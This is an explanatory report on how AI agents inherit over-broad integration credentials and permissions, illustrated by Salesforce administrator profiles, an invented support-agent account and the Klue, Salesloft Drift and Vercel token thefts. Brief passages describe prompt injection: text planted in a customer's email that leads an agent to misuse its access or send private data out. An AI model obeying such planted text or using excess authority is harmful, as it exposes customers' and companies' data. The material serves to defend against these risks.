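# Over-broad integration credentials and permissions as a risk in deploying AI agents

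## Integration accounts and the access an AI agent inherits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a customer's record or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. To act on a company's systems, the agent needs an account there, and the account's permissions limit what the agent can do. Companies often give it an existing account that somebody set up years earlier for different software. The agent can then do whatever that account can do, including things the agent's designers never had in mind. The extra permissions may go unused for a long time, but if the agent makes a mistake or an outsider tricks it, the system will accept any resulting request that those permissions allow.

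Many of these accounts are integration users, also called service accounts, which software rather than a person uses to log in to another system. For example, a marketing tool might use one to copy new contacts out of a customer database every night. Salesforce, which sells a widely used database for customer and sales records, recommends a dedicated integration user with only the minimum access. In the same post, it acknowledges that many organizations instead connect outside tools through the system administrator's own account.

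### How software logs in

A request must pass two checks. Authentication establishes which account is making the request, and authorization determines whether that account may perform the operation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes the two because they fail in different ways. Even with a valid credential, an agent may have no legitimate reason to make a particular request.

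The simplest credential is a password, which the program stores and presents as a person would. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a standard that offers an alternative, lists the problems with this approach. The program can reach everything the password's owner can, and the owner cannot limit it to part of the data or to a period of time. To cut off one program, the owner must change the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. A break-in at any of these programs exposes the password and all the data it protects.

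An API key is a secret string that a system issues to a program for use with its API (application programming interface, the set of requests the system accepts from other software). Any program that holds the key can use it, and Surapani and colleagues note that the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one with the same key. Keys also tend to give access to a whole account, and companies revoke them manually and irregularly.

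OAuth replaces the shared password with an approval. The owner of the data approves an application's request, and a server that both sides trust issues the application an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope (the written limit on what the token allows) and lifetime. Hardt gives the example of a person who lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without giving it her password. Access tokens expire, so the server may also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope without another approval. This is convenient for an agent that works all day, but an approval can remain in effect after the person who gave it has forgotten it.

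Scopes control access only coarsely. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. A scope can also let an agent into a system without limiting what it can do there. Salesforce's *Headless Doesn't Mean Ungoverned* prescribes a set-up for outside agents in which the application needs only two scopes, one to admit the agent to the tool servers and one to keep the session alive. The permissions of the account the agent logs in with determine which records it can read or change, so someone who reviewed only the token would learn very little about the agent's access.

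### From a tool call to an operation

A language model produces text, and other software has to turn that text into action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement, in which "the model never runs anything on its own." The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. To use a tool, the model emits a structured request with the tool's name and the inputs filled in. The developer's code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, and the model either requests another tool or finishes.

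The account is used when the tool's code runs. If the model requests the record of a customer complaint, for example, the code attaches a stored credential and sends the request to the customer database. The database identifies the account from the credential, checks the account's permissions, and returns the record or denies the request. Whoever configured the tool chose the credential before the conversation began.

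Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an agent's software sends an access token with every request to a tool server on the web, and the server should refuse a request whose token lacks the necessary scope. But the protocol makes this mechanism optional. For a tool server that communicates over the local machine's standard input and output, it directs developers to take credentials from the environment (the settings of the machine or process), so the agent works with whatever credential someone has left there.

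Broad permissions matter more for an agent than for the software that integration users were made for. A conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, whereas an agent chooses its calls as it goes, influenced by what it has just read. Surapani and colleagues treat this difference as the main novelty of agent identity. The old marketing tool may have logged in with an account that could delete every complaint on file, but its code contained no instruction to do so. If an agent is connected to the same account through a general-purpose tool, deletion becomes one of the calls it might make.

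### Whose account the agent uses

An agent can act as the person who is using it. Salesforce's *Employee Agents* describes assistants that act while logged in as the employee who prompted them, so the employee's own permissions apply. ServiceNow, a workflow software company, makes this the default and calls it "Dynamic User" in *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. Permissions used this way are called delegated permissions, and they limit the agent to what the signed-in person is allowed to do.

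Alternatively, the agent can have its own identity, which suits background work with nobody signed in. It then uses application permissions, which it holds in its own right. ServiceNow calls its version an "AI User" and reserves it for agents that need more privileges than the person invoking them has. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* gives three reasons for a separate identity: administrators can distinguish the agent's operations in logs from those of people and other software, fit the permissions to the agent, and retire it without leaving stray credentials behind. Standards for such identities are unsettled. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from the US government cybersecurity center NCCoE, is still soliciting comments.

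An agent may also borrow an older account that was set up for another program or for a person. As with an identity of the agent's own, one account handles every request, whoever is asking, but nobody chose its permissions with the agent in mind. Microsoft recommends against giving agents ordinary user accounts or service principals, its older kind of application account. It designed service principals for software with fixed behavior, and they come with no enforced sponsor and no log entries that mark the user as an agent. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security nonprofit OWASP, describes the same fault in a tool that is meant to read one person's documents but connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's.

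Microsoft and Salesforce sell the arrangements they recommend, so they have a commercial interest in their advice. But the mechanism they warn about does not depend on their products, because any program that logs in with an account gets that account's permissions. People presumably reuse an existing account because it is faster, since its credential works on the first day.

### Effective authority and least privilege

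To measure the problem one needs to separate what an agent can do from what its deployers want it to do. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define an agent's effective authority at a given time as the set of operation–resource pairs it can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool server in its reach. "Delete, cases" is one such pair and "read, cases" another. The intended scope is the set of pairs that the people deploying the agent meant it to have. Excess authority is the difference between the two sets:

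excess authority = effective authority − intended scope

The definition covers tools as well as accounts. If an agent's only tool can only read complaints, the agent cannot delete them, even if the account behind the tool could. That protection lasts as long as the tool stays narrow and the agent has no other way to use the credential. The phrase "at a given time" matters because adding a tool or widening a token's permissions expands the agent's effective authority, even if the agent itself doesn't change.

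An agent can also have fewer permissions than it needs. Someone notices and fixes this because the agent fails at its job, whereas excess permissions produce no error message.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a programmer who connects an assistant to the code-hosting site GitHub with an older type of token. The token covers every repository (a folder in which a project keeps its code) that the programmer can access. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in all of those repositories. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

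This arrangement breaks the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight design principles for secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko (2017) reprints the passage in *Principles*, for a university course on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument is that limiting a program's privileges limits the damage it can do when it goes wrong. They add that when someone does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

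Almost everyone in the field accepts the principle of least privilege, but few systems follow it. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts used 1% of the permissions they held, and a survey of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% held more permissions than they needed. They suggest this is partly because the holders never use most of the extra permissions, so nobody notices them.

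### Why a prompt does not reduce authority

Developers usually give an agent written instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user types anything. A line there such as "only read cases, and never delete anything" affects which calls the model is likely to make, but it does not reduce the account's excess authority. The database receives the credential and the request but not the prompt, so a deletion request will succeed if the account is allowed to delete cases.

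So a prompt makes the agent less likely to use its excess authority but does not reduce that authority. The protection depends on how reliably the model follows instructions. The model can misread an ambiguous request or follow instructions planted in a customer's email, an attack known as prompt injection. OWASP therefore advises developers to enforce authorization in the systems that receive the requests rather than let a language model decide what it may do, and Salesforce tells system designers that they cannot rely on an agent's internal guardrails. Parkinson and colleagues go further, with a design that treats the model as a potential adversary and requires the limits on authority to hold "whatever the model does".

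A rule against deleting cases works differently when it is enforced outside the prompt. If an administrator removes the account's delete permission, or a developer adds code that blocks every deletion request before it reaches the database, the agent can no longer delete cases by that route, however it interprets its instructions.

### An invented example: crm-sync

A hypothetical company wants an agent to help its support desk. When a customer writes in, the agent should read the case (the record of the customer's problem), read the customer's contact record and draft a reply. A support employee checks the draft and sends it. The agent is therefore meant to have three permissions, which do not include sending mail.

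The company connects the agent through an integration user called crm-sync, which was created in 2019 for a marketing tool the company has since dropped. The account has an administrator profile (a profile is the baseline set of permissions for a Salesforce user account). It can create, read, update and delete all eight types of record in the customer database, and it can send mail from the support, billing and finance director's mailboxes. The agent's connection passes on any request that these permissions allow.

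| What crm-sync can reach | Operations | Authorities | The agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | create, read, update, delete | 4 | read |
| Contacts | create, read, update, delete | 4 | read |
| Draft replies | create, read, update, delete | 4 | create |
| Accounts, leads, opportunities, campaigns, invoices | the same four on each | 20 | none |
| Support, billing and finance director's mailboxes | send | 3 | none |
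| Total | | 35 | 3 |

Four operations on each of eight record types make 32 authorities, and the mailboxes add 3 more, for a total of 35. The agent needs only 3 of them, so the other 32, or 91%, are excess.

The percentage is useful for showing that something is badly wrong, but much less useful for showing how dangerous it is, because it gives every operation the same weight. Reading an old marketing campaign counts as much as writing to a supplier as the finance director. Weights help only a little. Parkinson and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, 1 for a read and 3 for a write. If sending mail counts as a write, crm-sync scores 89, of which the agent needs 5, so the excess is 94%. If an administrator removed every excess authority except the finance director's mailbox, the unweighted excess would drop to one in four, but perhaps the worst item on the list would remain.

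Counting permissions also misses dangerous combinations. Parkinson and colleagues warn that when an agent has access to private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside world, an attacker can plant text that makes the agent send the data out. The support agent has to read private contact records and customers' messages, which anyone can write. Its intended scope includes no outside channel of its own, because a person sends the replies, but a single mailbox permission gives it one.

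The count also leaves out permissions over the system's own settings, which do not fit a grid of records and operations. According to Salesforce, a tool with full administrator access can create and delete users, reset their passwords, log in as any of them, and create and assign new sets of permissions. An agent that can log in as any user can do anything those users can, so the count of 35 is a lower bound.

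## Administrator profiles on integration accounts

The hypothetical account crm-sync can change every record in the customer database because it has an administrator profile. The profile's effect is hard to tell from its name because Salesforce checks several settings before allowing a request, and only some of them still limit an administrator.

### How Salesforce decides a request

Every account has a user license, which limits the permissions the account can have. A permission set cannot add access that the license does not support, according to *Required permissions for Salesforce Nonprofit Cloud and Education Cloud integrations*, a setup guide from Fundraise Up, which sells donation software to charities.

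Salesforce's *Best Practices for Configuring Your Integration User*, updated in April 2024, recommends a license made for integration users. An account with this license can log in only through the API and starts with no access to any type of record. But an add-on to the license makes the permissions of the standard administrator profile available, so the license alone doesn't prevent someone from giving the account most of an administrator's permissions.

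Within the license's limit, Salesforce combines the permissions in the account's profile with those in all its permission sets, so the account can delete cases if any one of them allows it. Permission sets only add permissions. The invented company therefore could not restrict crm-sync by giving it a new "support agent" permission set with three permissions, because the account would still have all the permissions in its administrator profile.

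Field-level security determines which fields the account can read or edit. For example, an account might be able to read contacts but not their dates of birth.

Sharing settings determine which individual records the account can reach. A company can make cases private by default, so that each account sees only the cases it owns, and then open up others through its hierarchy of roles or through sharing rules, such as one that lets the billing team read all refund disputes. An ordinary account needs all three kinds of access at once:

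access to a field = permission for the type of record AND permission for the field AND access to the individual record

Suppose the invented company keeps its cases private and a refund dispute belongs to the billing team. An agent that searches for the dispute with an ordinary support account finds nothing, because the account has permission to read cases but no sharing rule gives it access to this one. An agent that uses crm-sync finds the case and can delete it.

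The difference comes from two permissions in the administrator profile. View All Data lets an account read every record regardless of the sharing settings, and Modify All Data lets it edit and delete them too. Salesforce also has narrower versions, View All and Modify All, that override the sharing settings for one type of record. Fundraise Up asks for these permissions on four record types when a charity moves an existing connection to a new integration user, so that the new user can reach records that someone else created or owns.

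None of these permissions overrides field-level security, so an account can have Modify All Data and still be unable to see a hidden field. But an administrator profile includes permissions to manage users, profiles and permission sets, which the account can use to make the field visible to itself.

### Permission to change permissions

An account that can edit records can damage the data it reaches, and if it can also edit permissions, it can give itself access to more. The count of 35 for crm-sync was therefore a lower bound.

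Parkinson and colleagues' scoring scheme separates administering, which means changing settings or who may do what, from reading and writing, and they suggest a weight of 9 for it. They note that Amazon's cloud platform also classifies permissions management separately from writing. The higher weight is an improvement on treating all permissions alike, but it still counts one administrative permission as equal to three write permissions, even though an account could use it to obtain any number of write permissions.

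The consequences are also harder to undo. An employee can restore a customer's phone number after an agent overwrites it, but if the agent creates a second administrator account, that account keeps working even after the company restricts or deletes crm-sync.

An integration account can have the power to change its own permissions without an administrator profile. Fundraise Up requires the Manage Profiles and Permission Sets permission because its software sets field-level access on the integration user's own profile when a charity connects it. A charity that later hides a field from the account relies on the software not to reverse the setting. That is fairly safe with conventional software, but riskier if somebody connects an agent to the same account through a general-purpose tool.

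### Why integration users become administrators

Salesforce calls the administrator profile the "easiest way out" when someone sets up a new integration. The alternative is to start with almost no permissions, test the integration in a copy of the system, and add permissions until it works, partly by trial and error. Salesforce then advises monitoring the integration for a month. An administrator profile lets the person skip these steps, and no error appears later to show that they were skipped.

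Trial and error also depends on useful error messages. In singhanubhav's post on the forum of the electronic signature company Docusign, a customer tried to replace an administrator account with an integration user and got the message "An error occurred while updating the connect configuration." Another forum member answered in December 2024 that an integration user would work with all the necessary permissions, but didn't list them.

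peter.g (2025), in *Docusign Gen for Salesforce*, got further. This customer had set up a dedicated integration user, and electronic signatures worked, but generating a document failed with an error about a link between two records. Permission to view all data did not help, nor did permission to query all files. Only Modify All Data cleared the error, which the customer called "rather extreme." The customer suspected a much smaller cause: the software made another user the owner of the new document and then lacked the right to attach it to the original record. If that is correct, the integration needed the right to attach one document, and the permission that fixed the problem covered every record in the database.

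People also become reluctant to remove access once something depends on it. MegRTLit, another Docusign customer, became an administrator of the company's Docusign account to create some custom fields. When MegRTLit gave up the role, other people could no longer send documents, and the customer could not tell why.

When several integrations share one account, that account needs every permission that any of them needs. If three integrations need five different permissions each, the shared account has 15, and each integration has ten that it doesn't need. If one of them requires an administrator profile, they all get one. Salesforce recommends a separate user for each integration to avoid these excess permissions and to limit what a break-in exposes.

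Moving an integration off an administrator's account later can disrupt work. Dropbox Sign, an e-signature product, sends all of a customer's requests through one connected Salesforce user. Dropbox recommends keeping that user permanently, because switching users prevents open signature requests from being completed in Salesforce and makes existing templates inaccessible. A company that connected Dropbox Sign through an administrator's account therefore has a practical reason to keep using that account.

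### What vendors ask for

Vendors sometimes ask for the administrator profile themselves. In Salesforce's post, an employee recalls several vendors who requested an administrator account when asked about minimum access. Most of the integrations worked without one. In rare cases the software did need the profile, apparently because it looked for the profile by name. These are one person's recollections, but vendors' own instructions show a similar pattern.

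In March 2023 Dan, a customer on Salesforce's Trailhead forum, quoted a Docusign guide that required "Salesforce System Administrator access" for the integration user. The guide also required multi-factor authentication to be turned off for API logins in that user's profile. The only specific reply advised avoiding any application with such a requirement and asking the vendor exactly what access it needed.

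Docusign's position had softened by July 2025. A customer, peter.g, followed a Docusign article on making a standard Salesforce user the integration user. This worked for signatures but not for document generation, and peter.g found no mention of Modify All Data in Docusign's documentation. A forum moderator suggested opening a support case. At least one Docusign function therefore works without an administrator, but a customer who needs another may end up granting much of an administrator's access.

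Among other signature products, Adobe's has a ready-made permission set for its integration user that includes "all admin access as well as access to all org data." Dropbox recommends an administrator profile but says it isn't strictly required. Dropbox Sign's *User Permissions to Send for Signature* describes a way to limit the connected user to the API, with a warning that most customers should not use it.

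Fundraise Up and Pylon, which makes customer-support software, both list the permissions they need, but the lists are very different. Pylon's *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?*, updated in August 2026, also lists permissions that its core integration doesn't need.

| | Docusign guide quoted in 2023 | Fundraise Up | Pylon, core integration |
|---|---|---|---|
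| Account | administrator | full user license | dedicated integration user |
| Access to records | all | create, read, edit and delete on 11 types | create, read and edit on 2 types; read on 2 more |
| Modify All Data | yes | yes, or a permission to change the database's structure | no |
| Permission to change profiles or permission sets | yes | yes | no |

Fundraise Up requires 44 permissions on types of record. Pylon requires eight, and it never requires permission to delete records. These totals don't prove that Fundraise Up requires too much, because the two products do different jobs and Pylon's optional features need more permissions. The system permissions are more revealing. Fundraise Up needs its most powerful ones to create a custom field and set access to it when a charity connects or reconnects the software. Unless someone removes these permissions, the integration user keeps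 them during the separate task of copying donations each day.

Fundraise Up also rules out the free integration license, because that license doesn't support everything the connection process requires. A charity can't fully follow both Salesforce's advice and Fundraise Up's instructions.

### How common unused permissions are

Forum posts show how accounts become too powerful but not how often this happens. The two figures quoted earlier, that 1% of cloud permissions are used and that 99.8% of GitHub workflows have too many permissions, come from studies that measured quite different things.

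Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* draws on more than 500 risk assessments of organizations that use Microsoft, Amazon and Google cloud platforms. Microsoft found that identities (the accounts of people or programs) used 1% of the permissions they had, and that more than half had access to everything. Programs' identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and more than 80% of those identities had done nothing in the previous 90 days.

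Microsoft published the report to promote its product for finding and removing unused permissions, and does not explain how it chose the organizations or calculated the average. Two features of the data push the percentage down. The three platforms had over 40,000 permissions between them, so an identity with access to everything would have to perform 400 different operations to reach 1%. Inactive identities, which made up more than 60% of the total, also count as zero. If the 1% is a simple average, the active ones used about 2.5%. That is still very little, but it partly reflects how many services the platforms offer. When a platform adds a service, an administrator's share of unused permissions grows even though nobody has granted anything.

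Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) repeated the analysis with 2023 data on 209 million identities belonging to customers of the same product. These identities used 2% of their permissions, and those belonging to programs used 3%. The share of program identities that were inactive fell from 80% to 40% in a year. Microsoft credits its product for the fall, but the mix of customers may also have changed, so the two reports are weak evidence of a trend. In both years, more than half of all identities had access to everything.

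The GitHub figure is better supported but measures something narrower. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, which are automated jobs that test or publish code, from 213,854 repositories. The US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the defense research agency DARPA funded the work. At the time, GitHub let every workflow change its repository unless the developer added a line setting different permissions. Only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, had such a line, and 62% of those restricted the workflow to reading. The paper calls the other 99.8% overprivileged.

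The researchers counted developers who had left a default alone, but did not check which workflows needed write access. They argue that most such workflows don't need to change code, which is plausible for one that only runs tests. But they found their repositories by searching records from 2019 to July 2021 for activity by GitHub's automation account, and they acknowledge that this favors workflows that update repositories or call GitHub's own functions. Some of these presumably needed the permission. The study does establish that almost nobody narrows a broad default. GitHub has since made read-only the default for new organizations and new personal repositories, so the 99.8% figure describes an earlier period.

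There is less evidence from more recent years. In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity Security* (2025), insecure identities and risky permissions ranked as the top cloud security risk, but the survey covered people's concerns rather than what accounts can do. Parkinson and colleagues still relied on the 2022 and 2023 figures in October 2026. None of these studies counted Salesforce integration users, so the share with an administrator profile is unknown.

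### Unused and unneeded permissions

Microsoft recommends adjusting permissions to past activity, which assumes that an account doesn't need permissions it hasn't used. This assumption is often right, but it depends on how far back the review looks. For example, a review of the 90 days before a randomly chosen date has about a three-in-four chance of missing a job that runs once a year to close the company's accounts. If an administrator then removes the permissions the job needs, it will fail at year-end, when the finance department has the least time to investigate. Looking back 13 months would avoid this mistake.

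A company keeps an emergency account so that someone can get in when the normal login system breaks. Ideally nobody ever uses it, so no period of monitoring its use is long enough to show which permissions it needs. Those depend on what might happen, and the company has to establish them by asking the people responsible for recovery and by rehearsing the emergency.

An integration also doesn't necessarily need every permission it uses. The Docusign integration in peter.g's account used Modify All Data, so a report on unused permissions would not flag it, even though the task probably needed much narrower access.

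When an agent shares an account, usage records can also overstate the permissions the agent needs. Suppose the year-end job ran through crm-sync. The records would correctly show that the account needs permission to edit invoices, but the support agent would still not need it.

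## Access that was never revoked

Stale authority is access that nobody revoked after its original purpose ended. The invented account crm-sync has some, because it still works although the company dropped the marketing tool that used it. Suppose the tool needed 4 of the account's 35 authorities: reading contacts, reading leads, creating campaigns and updating campaigns. The support agent needs only the first, so the other 3 are stale. The account's remaining 29 excess authorities, including the right to send mail as the finance director, had no purpose in 2019 either. An administrator who removed only the stale authorities would therefore leave 29 of the 32 excess ones in place.

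### Stale, excessive, dormant and ownerless access

Access can be stale, excessive, dormant or ownerless. Each fault can occur alone, but old accounts often have several at once, which makes the faults easy to confuse.

A company might stop sending a newsletter but leave running the nightly job that copies contacts to the newsletter service. The job's access is then stale but not dormant, because the job still uses it every night. The access may also be exactly as broad as the job required, and an employee may still be responsible for it.

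The Docusign integration that peter.g set up had excessive permissions, but it wasn't stale. The company wanted the documents it generated and peter.g maintained it, but it couldn't work without permission to modify every record. An emergency account is dormant by design, although the company still needs it and the recovery team maintains it. Access can also lack an owner without having any other problem. A payroll export might run correctly for years after its maintainer leaves, with only the permissions it needs, but nobody would know whom to ask before changing it.

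Dormancy is the easiest of these faults for software to detect. Microsoft sells a tool that lists applications connected to Salesforce that have been inactive for, say, 90 days or more. The list would include the emergency account but miss the newsletter job. It would also miss crm-sync once the company connected the support agent, because the agent's logins would make the abandoned account look active.

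### Why access outlives its purpose

Somebody has to grant a new integration access before it can work, but nothing forces anyone to revoke that access when it is no longer needed. Microsoft observes that organizations often create applications for temporary or one-time use and rarely remove them afterward, so the applications keep their permissions. By then the people on the project have moved to other work, and the leftover access causes them no trouble.

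Staff departures can also leave access in place. The company normally closes the departing employee's own account, but an integration user is a separate account and stays open. The employee may have been the only person who knew what it was for. A successor who finds it has to either leave it open or close it and risk an outage like the one MegRTLit caused by giving up an administrator role. Companies can avoid some of this by giving each integration account an expiry date and a named owner.

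Changing a password may not cut off an application connected through OAuth, because the application uses tokens instead of the password. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) warns that these tokens survive password changes and that companies rarely audit them. The exact rules depend on the platform, but an employee who changes a password after a suspected break-in shouldn't assume that connected applications have lost access.

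Revoking a refresh token prevents the application from obtaining new access tokens, but a session that is already open may continue for a while. The security company Huntress (2026), a victim of one of the thefts described below, therefore advises companies to end all active sessions with an affected service as well as revoking the integration.

A vendor's access to a customer's data can continue after the customer stops paying or the vendor shuts down the product. The platform that holds the data may still have a record of the customer's approval, and the vendor may still have the token. Stored keys have the same problem. After a break-in, the website and application hosting company Vercel (2026) warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not be enough. The keys they had stored there would still open other systems, so they had to replace the keys before deleting anything.

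Three thefts between August 2025 and June 2026 involved access of this kind. In all three, people used the stolen tokens, and no AI agent chose to misuse its access. The thefts therefore do not show how often an agent would misuse a similar grant. They do show how much a grant allows, because a platform such as Salesforce applies the same permissions to a thief's script and to an agent.

### Klue, June 2026

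Klue sells software that gathers information about its customers' competitors. The software connects to systems such as Salesforce and the sales-call service Gong, and Klue stores OAuth tokens for those connections.

In 2022 Klue created a credential for a limited pilot of an integration with an outside product. It later abandoned the integration but never revoked the credential, according to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*. When the article appeared, Klue had not identified the credential's owner or explained why it still worked four years later.

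On June 11, 2026, attackers inserted code into the Klue service that manages customers' connections. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), which reports the findings of the security firm Klue hired, attributes the insertion to a stolen GitHub personal access token, which lets software use GitHub with a particular person's access. The code collected customers' credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

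The US brokerage regulator FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) describes how the attackers then used the tokens to bypass Klue, enter customers' Salesforce systems directly and copy data in bulk with automated scripts. Salesforce alerted Klue to suspicious activity on June 12. That morning Klue shut down the affected parts of its service, disabled the GitHub tokens and replaced the OAuth credentials, but the attackers had already copied the data. CrowdStrike found no sign of them in Klue's systems after that day, and Salesforce disabled the integration on June 17. The attackers needed roughly a day to use the old credential, which had worked for about four years.

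Published accounts describe the original credential differently. FINRA calls it a service-account credential. Huntress describes a "long-disused but still active credential" that Klue had made to prototype an integration. Klue first referred publicly to a "legacy credential associated with an integration service", as quoted in BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*, but in its later summary it mentioned only the GitHub token and not the prototype. The simplest reading is that these all describe one credential, but Klue has not confirmed this. CrowdStrike could not determine how the attackers obtained the GitHub token.

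The stolen data came from sales and support work. Huntress lost business contact details, price quotes and salespeople's notes on possible deals. The attackers took names, phone numbers, email and postal addresses, and the contents of support conversations from the password-manager company LastPass, according to The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach*. Huntress believes the attackers exported everything they could reach without checking whether it was useful. One of its stolen files looked alarming because its title included the name of the payment company Stripe, but Huntress had installed that integration and never used it, so the file contained only a few details such as creation dates.

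When BetaKit reported on the breach, Klue had not said how many customers were affected. FINRA counted more than a dozen organizations that had confirmed they were affected, and SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* later put the number at about two dozen. A second group of criminals, who said they had obtained the data from the original attackers, claimed there were 195. This group was demanding payment itself, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But companies don't always announce such losses, so the confirmed number is probably too low.

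Klue's fixes focused on how its own programmers and software log in. It blocked personal access tokens across its GitHub organization and moved existing workflows to other methods, including short-lived credentials. It also added automated searches for exposed secrets, more detailed logs and a list of approved GitHub actions (reusable workflow steps). These changes would make a forgotten credential less likely to remain useful for four years. Klue did not list any reduction in what its customers' tokens can access, so a thief who obtained them another way might still be able to copy the same data.

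The stale credential in this case was the one from the 2022 pilot. If it was the GitHub token, it was also too broad, because it was issued for a small experiment but could change the code that handled every customer's connection. The customers' tokens were stolen, but nothing suggests that their grants as a whole were stale, since the customers were still using Klue's product. Some grants may have been broader than Klue needed, but the reports don't compare the product's needs with its permissions. A customer could have removed every old grant from its own Salesforce system and still lost data because of an old credential at Klue.

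That may be why so many of the victims were security companies. Huntress, LastPass, Tanium and Recorded Future presumably know how to manage credentials, but had no control over the one that was forgotten.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to potential customers on a company's website and connects to Salesforce to keep track of those conversations. The sales-software company Salesloft bought Drift in 2024, according to The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*.

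The attack began in Salesloft's GitHub account, which the intruders could access between March and June 2025. According to the company's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud platform, where they obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account.

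*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, describes the next stage. From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used the tokens to export data from Salesforce. They first counted a company's customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and then retrieved the records. One query requested up to 10,000 cases. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. Google considers finding these credentials the main purpose of the operation. The attackers deleted the records of their query jobs, but the separate activity logs survived.

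Larsen said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce told the same outlet that a "small number of customers" had been affected. The statements could both be true, since 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers and some of the "potentially impacted" organizations may have lost nothing. The 700 figure is therefore not a count of confirmed thefts.

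The damage also extended beyond Salesforce. On August 9 the attackers used tokens from another Drift product, Drift Email, to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft had initially indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but on August 28 Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. The search-software company Elastic (2025) found that its Salesforce system was unaffected but that the email integration had exposed one of its mailboxes.

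Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on August 20, 12 days after the first known theft, and according to Google the attacks then stopped. Prompt revocation is difficult partly because these attacks are hard to detect. Microsoft reviewed this and similar campaigns, including Klue and a November 2025 theft through applications from the software company Gainsight. It found that the attackers' requests came through approved applications and often looked just like the integrations' ordinary activity, so monitoring for unusual logins revealed little.

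Nothing in Google's report indicates that the customers' grants were stale. Some companies may have stopped using Drift and left it connected, and the attackers could have used those tokens too, but nobody has published a count. The clearest case of excessive access was at Salesloft. Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, told CyberScoop that one token stolen from the company gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift. Without knowing how each customer used Drift, it is harder to judge whether a chat agent needed to read so many types of Salesforce record.

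Drift was an AI agent, but its language model played no reported part in the attack. The thieves took its tokens and sent their own requests to Salesforce. The attack is still relevant to agents because customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support cases, and any account that can read a case can read the secrets in it. The invented support agent has to read cases to do its job. Even if the company removed all 32 of crm-sync's excess authorities, a thief with the credential could search the cases for secrets, unless the company had also limited which cases the account could reach.

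### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

In June 2025 the startup Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents take actions in their other applications. *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai's statement on the incident, reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but Vercel's settings apparently allowed an employee to approve this access to its Google Workspace, which held the company's mail and documents.

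The breach at Context.ai may have begun when an employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. The security company Hudson Rock found that malware had infected the employee's computer in February 2026 and stolen work credentials. Its logs showed the employee searching for and downloading the cheats, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026). In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired CrowdStrike, informed one customer that it believed was affected, and shut the environment down, retiring the office suite. But the intruder had probably already copied some users' OAuth tokens, which Context.ai learned only in April, after Vercel supplied new information.

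The attacker used one of those tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel, the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment containing some customers' environment variables. These are settings that an application reads when it runs, and often include passwords and keys for other systems. Trend Micro points out that Vercel has not disclosed exactly how the attacker got from the Workspace account into Vercel's own systems. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the damage a narrower grant would have prevented.

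Another broad default made matters worse. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that no one could read it back, but Vercel left this protection off unless they turned it on. The attacker read variables that customers had not marked. Koishybayev and colleagues' study of GitHub workflows suggests that few people change a default like this. Vercel announced on April 20 that new variables would be sensitive by default.

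Vercel initially reported that the theft affected a "limited subset" of its customers, and later found a small number of additional affected accounts. It has not published a total. Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered the data for $2 million, but a Google analyst judged that the seller was probably an imposter. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026, about six months after announcing it.

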